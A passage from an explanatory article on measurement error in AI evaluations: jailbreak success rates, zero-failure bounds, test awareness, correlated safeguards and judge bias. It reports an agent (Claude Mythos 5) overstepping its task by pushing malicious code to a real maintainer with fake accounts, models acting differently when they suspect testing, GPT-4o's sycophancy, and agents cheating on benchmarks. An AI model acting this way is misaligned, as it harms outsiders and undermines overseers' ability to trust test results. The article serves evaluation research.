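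Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of 17 techniques. On Llama 2 7B, the best technique had a success rate of 88%, counting any success in about 50 tries, compared with 31% for unaltered requests given a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave unaltered requests 50 tries, with sampling settings that made the replies more varied, the rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the technique's apparent advantage seems to have come from counting any success across many tries.

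To convert a one-try rate into a many-try rate, we need to know how the successes are spread over the requests. Suppose one model always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try. Both have a one-try rate of 1%, but over 392 tries the first model's rate is still 1% and the second's is 98%. In Larsen's data, models complied in about 6% of all replies, and about 13% of model-request pairs produced at least one compliance in 20 tries. If every pair had the same 6% chance on each try, about 70% would have done so.

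The one-try rate is closer to what happens when ordinary users send such requests once, and the many-try rate is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. But the many-try rate is much more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, for the same reason that choosing the highest of many scores turns noise into bias. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies at random. A model that refuses everything would have a one-try rate of 1%, but if the judge checked all 392 replies to each request, the model would appear to fail on 98% of requests.

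### Test requests that are not harmful

A test's questions can also make it measure the wrong thing. The study of 17 techniques used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any special technique, models complied with 31 to 52% of them on the first try, and with 80 to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

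A model that answered only the two allowed questions would have an attack success rate of 20% in that category. If it also answered the seven borderline ones and refused only the clear violation, the rate would be 90%. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The error therefore gives better scores to models that refuse too much, and neither more tries nor a better judge of compliance would correct it.

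### What zero failures can show

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it.

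AISI then built a simulated test of the same kind of behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The test has 100 scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and a clearly authorised target. A run counts as a failure if the model tries to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. Another model simulated all the outside services, so nobody was harmed.

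| Model | Runs | Failures | Main reason in the model's reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
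| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A model can pass every run of a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 1.0%, so the result for Opus 5.5 rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

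The 300 runs were three tries at each of 100 scenarios, so they may not be independent. If a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the second and third tries would add no information, and the bound would be about 3%. Adding new scenarios therefore tightens the bound more reliably than repeating old ones.

For GPT-5.5, 500 runs without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.6% if the runs are independent. This is lower than the limit for Opus 5.5, but it may be less reassuring because GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical barriers, so the model might fail more often where an attack is easier.

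The bound also covers only behaviour under test. A 1% bound from simulator runs would hold in real use only if the model behaved the same way in both. OpenAI added a similar warning to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, was already common a year before AISI's study. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

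Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues used both. They searched each model's written reasoning for suspicions that the task was an alignment test, and they asked the model afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified the task's purpose in 45% of its answers to the later question.

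The 2% figure could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. The 45% figure could be too high, because the later question raises a possibility the model may not have considered during the task. OpenAI's measure of "verbalized metagaming", which covers reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded, also counts only what the model writes.

Awareness of being tested seems to be increasing in new models. Järviniemi and colleagues found much more of it in the Claude models released after Mythos 5. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. If recognising a test improves a model's behaviour,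 similar scores could hide a decline in its behaviour when it doesn't think it is being tested.

### Which way awareness biases a score

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that could bias a score in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test would overstate its failure rate. The test would understate that rate if the model behaved better than usual because it thought it was taking an alignment test.

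GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of the first belief. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% failure rate may therefore overstate how often it would fail on real systems. Even in a simulation, though, the attacks were outside the task it had been given.

Developers have good reason not to dismiss such failures, because models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models said they were in a simulation during real internal use. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is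 not real.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. AISI's test ranks the two models the other way round, with GPT-6 Astra at 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7%. With hundreds of runs per model, AISI's 25-point gap is far too large to be noise. The tests must differ systematically, perhaps in their scenarios, in what counts as a failure, or in how easily each model recognises the test. Running either test more often would not show which ranking holds in real use.

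The second belief matters most for the newest Claude models. These models had failure rates close to zero in AISI's test, but they also recognised it as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

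An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of the runs it does not recognise. Its expected failure rate in the test is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%

which is a tenth of its rate when it suspects nothing. There is a 22% chance that 300 runs would contain no failures at all.

If the developer knew which 30 of the 300 runs the model had not recognised as tests, those 30 alone would give an upper limit of 9.5% instead of 1%. But developers cannot identify these runs reliably, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the model recognised every run as a test, the results would put no limit on how it behaves when it does not recognise one.

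### Does voiced awareness cause the good behaviour?

A model that writes "this may be a test" and then behaves well may have behaved well for another reason. It may already have been inclined to refuse, and listed the suspicion as one more reason. Training that makes a model more careful could also lead it both to notice odd details and to avoid harm. In either case, the low failure rate might carry over to real use, and a researcher who attributed it to test awareness would underrate a genuine improvement.

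The evidence that test awareness affects behaviour is mostly correlational. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts from Opus 5.5 and concluded that recognising an alignment test generally led it not to attack. Claude models with more test awareness also failed less. But the newer models were also trained differently from Mythos 5, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of awareness.

AISI's replay of the July incident comes closest to an experiment on this question, although it concerns whether the model thinks its target is real. The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulator, and separately asked it about the situation.

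After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The replay supports the view that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to the causes of its behaviour. Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it frequently cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many real developers keep in their projects. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They describe this as motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that help a model complete its task.

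This evidence is limited because the models answered the questions separately from the task, so they may have held different beliefs while working. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked despite saying that this would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. Finally, a model's belief about its target could have little effect even if its belief about being graded has a large one.

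A more direct test would compare failure rates before and after reducing a model's awareness without changing the task, for example by replacing the details that give a simulation away. If failures became more common, awareness had been lowering the measured rate. If the rate stayed the same, either awareness had not mattered or the model still recognised the test but had stopped mentioning it. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, but its replay did not include this comparison.

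## What goes wrong when one is taken for the other

If a team mistakes systematic bias for random noise, it collects more data and grows more confident in a wrong answer. The opposite mistake leads it to correct a bias that may not exist, which can make its scores worse.

More data makes the first mistake worse. Suppose again that a judge overstates a model's pass rate by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each verdict, and that the team calculates the usual 95% interval from the scatter of the verdicts.

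| Verdicts | Margin of error | Chance that the interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 92% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 83% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 48% |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 2% |

With 1,600 verdicts, the interval looks precise and is almost certainly wrong.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

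OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

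The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions.

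The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

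Much of this fits a systematic error. The model's answers shifted in one direction, and OpenAI links the shift to ratings that lean the same way. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was not an independent check on a model trained on them. Testing ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. The expert testers provided a different kind of measurement, but OpenAI discounted their doubts much as one might discount noise. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

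The accounts do not establish how large the error was or what caused it. OpenAI published no scores, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report how much sycophancy each change produced on its own. The offline evaluations did not track sycophancy, so they may have been accurate about everything they measured. Whether the user ratings were wrong depends on what they were meant to measure. They may have accurately recorded what people liked at that moment and still have been a biased measure of what OpenAI says it wanted, which was long-term satisfaction without flattery.

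### Safeguards that fail together

Safety arguments often combine several imperfect checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, all three miss a problem only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they fail on the same cases, together they still miss 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Even a small overlap matters. In the next table, some problems escape every check, and the rest of each check's 10% is independent.

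| Problems that escape every check | Missed by three checks | Missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If just 1% of problems escape every check of this kind, the three checks together miss more than ten times as many problems as they would if they failed independently, and adding a fourth hardly helps.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many weaknesses. Dung and Mai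 therefore recommend that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails in the same conditions as the others. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure failure rates.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared errors in a narrower case, the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Yang tested four LLM judges and a set of fixed rules on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent checks. By a measure similar in purpose to the effective number of judges, two LLM judges were worth between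 1.2 and 1.6 independent checks, while the rules and one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

A check's accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the others. One extension of the rules cut their misses by 20% but caught nothing that the panels of three judges had let through. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from some actions being hard for any judge; the estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. The rules and judges erred almost independently, but that may not hold elsewhere. On one outside set of actions, the rules missed more than half, and their errors overlapped more with the judges'. The study also included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker would look for cases that all of them miss.

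The same mistake can occur in the research that supports a safety claim. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the work of showing that the next model is safe. They imagine ten papers that all point to safety but rest on the same unstated assumption. Each paper could be sound given its stated uncertainty, yet the overall assessment would be far too confident.

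Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. Ten papers each report that the model passed a test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, the ten passes reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to about 1 in 530,000. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, and that an unsafe model would then pass every one. The chance that the model is unsafe then falls only to about 1 in 180, and ten more papers with the same assumption would barely change it.

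Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more errors than human research does, because AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. They also argue that training on human approval would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook. Their argument is about future systems, and the paper does not measure how correlated such research is.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives evidence that AI agents can already do useful safety research when success is easy to measure. The agents looked for training methods that reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one proposal. The study detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of cases. The methods were judged on benchmarks chosen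 in advance, so the result does not address tasks where human judgement is the only test. Any fault in a benchmark would also affect every method the agents tuned to it.

### When subtracting a bias makes the score worse

Correcting a bias requires an estimate of it, and the estimate has random error of its own. Suppose a judge's average score is too high by b. A team estimates this bias from calibration labels and subtracts the estimate. If the estimate is right on average, the subtraction removes b but adds the estimate's error. Apart from the noise in the judge's scores, which is the same either way,

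mean squared error without the correction = b²

mean squared error with the correction = variance of the estimate

The correction therefore helps only if the variance of the estimate is below b². If each label gives one difference between the judge's mark and the right one, and these differences have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the number of labels. The team then needs more than σ²/b² labels.

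For a judge with b = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, which gets about a quarter of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong, the threshold is 0.25/0.0025 = 100 labels.

| Calibration labels | No correction | Subtract the whole estimate | Subtract the best fraction of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |

Using 50 labels doubles the error, while using 400 reduces it by three-quarters. Fifty labels are also too few to show whether the judge is biased, because with so few, an unbiased judge would appear to be off by 5 points or more about 48% of the time.

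The last column shows a compromise, which is to subtract only part of the estimated bias. The best fraction to subtract is b²/(b² + variance of the estimate), which is a third with 50 labels and four-fifths with 400. The team doesn't know b, but it could use the typical size of the bias in similar judges.

Large biases are much easier to correct. The judge in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored answers about 0.7 points too low on average. With 100 reference labels, all four corrections tested brought its average to within 0.08 points of the reference. If the differences between the judge's and reference scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the threshold for a bias of this size would be only about two labels. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction also reduces bias only once the calibration set is large enough.

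Corrections for style can fail in the same way. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the scores of a simulated judge that had no bias towards elaborate answers, the share of the best answers it found fell from 86% to 79%. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the adjustment lowered the share from 52% to 43%. An adjustment fitted to the correct labels did help on pairs from the LLMBar benchmark in which the worse answer had been made to look attractive, raising the judge's accuracy from 58% to 86%. Filtering out inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk, since it may remove people with real but unusual opinions.

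### Do judges favour their own answers?

Many studies report that LLM judges prefer their own answers, and researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is bias. A judge that gives its own answers high scores may have written good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

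In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling for quality is not enough to isolate self-preference. Judges are often unsure about questions they cannot answer themselves, so a judge may vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no preference for its own work. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then repeated the comparison using another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

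Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, which was 19.3 points above the control. The control also changed which judges looked most biased, so a team relying on the older measurements could have focused on the wrong ones.

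The control shows that most of these errors do not depend on who wrote the answer, but it does not prove that 89.6% of the effect was random. Some of the errors could still be systematic, for example if the judge and the other models get the same fact wrong. And if the replacement answers come from closely related models, the control could subtract a real preference for the judge's own model family.

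Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found such a family preference. Judges from four families of open models compared answers by other models, some from their own family, in 9,312 trials. How much more support a judge gave its own family than the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95, so Awuni and colleagues asked whether a family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three judges.

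| Family | Obvious measure | Comparison of judges on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The obvious measure put Qwen's bias at 16.0 points, about twice the actual 7.6, because it counted the quality of Qwen's answers as bias. It also hid Yi's bias because Yi's answers were weak. Subtracting 16.0 points from Qwen's score would replace an error of 7.6 points with one of 8.4 points in the other direction. Correcting for a bias can therefore do harm if the estimate of that bias is itself biased, as well as if it has high variance.

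The corrected preference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts. Those verdicts were a noisy check, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Much of the preference seems to come from familiarity, because accounting for how predictable a judge found each text reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The models date from 2024, so newer judges may differ.

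*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so the judges could not recognise a writing style. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average than the other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly. After controls for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and without two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

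The same study found a different bias when judges were told who had made a set. They scored a set about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" instead of another model's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship would remove this bias, but repeated blind scoring would never reveal it.

These results are compatible. Most of the raw self-preference gap in older studies probably comes from differences in quality and from judging errors unrelated to authorship, but some judges favour text from their own model family, and labels can add to the bias. The experiment with story elements found no preference in blind scoring, but it had removed the familiar wording that may cause it. A team should therefore measure self-preference for its own judge and task before subtracting any correction from the scores.

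*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the cultural values language models show in surveys belong to the models or result from the survey design. It concluded that such surveys need systematic robustness checks.

### Repeats, different judges or outside labels

The next unit of budget should go wherever it reduces the mean squared error most. Suppose a team has 1,000 verdicts, split between two judges. All available judges overrate the model by 5 points on average, and their individual leanings vary around this with a standard deviation of 4 points. The mean squared error is

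0.05² + 0.04²/2 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.0025 + 0.0008 + 0.00025 = 0.00355

where the three parts are shared bias, differences between judges and noise. If a human label costs $1 and a verdict costs 1 cent, the team could spend its money as follows:

| Purchase | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0036 | 6.0 points |
| $400 on verdicts from the same two judges | 0.0033 | 5.7 points |
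| $400 on verdicts, with ten judges contributing equally | 0.0027 | 5.2 points |
| $50 on outside labels | 0.0053 | 7.2 points |
| $400 on outside labels | 0.0009 | 3.0 points |

The labels measure the combined bias of the two judges, so subtracting it removes both the bias they share and the bias specific to each. As before, 50 labels are too few.

In practice, the team can estimate the parts with a small pilot and then apply this rule:

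- **Buy repeats** if verdicts on the same answer vary a lot and the team needs a reliable score for that particular answer. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) recommends sending more of the repeated calls to answers whose scores vary most. For an average over many answers, new questions are usually better than repeats.
- **Buy different judges** if judges disagree consistently and their errors have little in common. A cheap judge can be the better purchase, since *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that a small specialised model may be more reliable in some domains than a costly general one.
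- **Buy outside labels** if repeats are stable and judges agree, but nobody has checked them against an independent measure. The team should buy enough to detect a bias that would matter. With σ = 0.5, correcting a 2-point bias is worthwhile only with more than 625 labels.

Once a team has some labels, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) offers a simple way to decide whether to buy more. The mix of labels and judge scores is best when the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. In the paper's example, which used 50 labels for 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the calibration. The best number of labels would have been about 170, which implies that a label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score and that the 50 labels took up only about 44% of the budget.

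New labels should also come from people who work independently. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research finding that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones, at least for some yes-or-no comparisons. If the labellers may share the judges' bias, a different kind of evidence is more useful than either. For a model suspected of flattering its users, a few hundred answers checked for accuracy by experts would be more useful than another million thumbs-up ratings, which would repeat the same kind of evidence.
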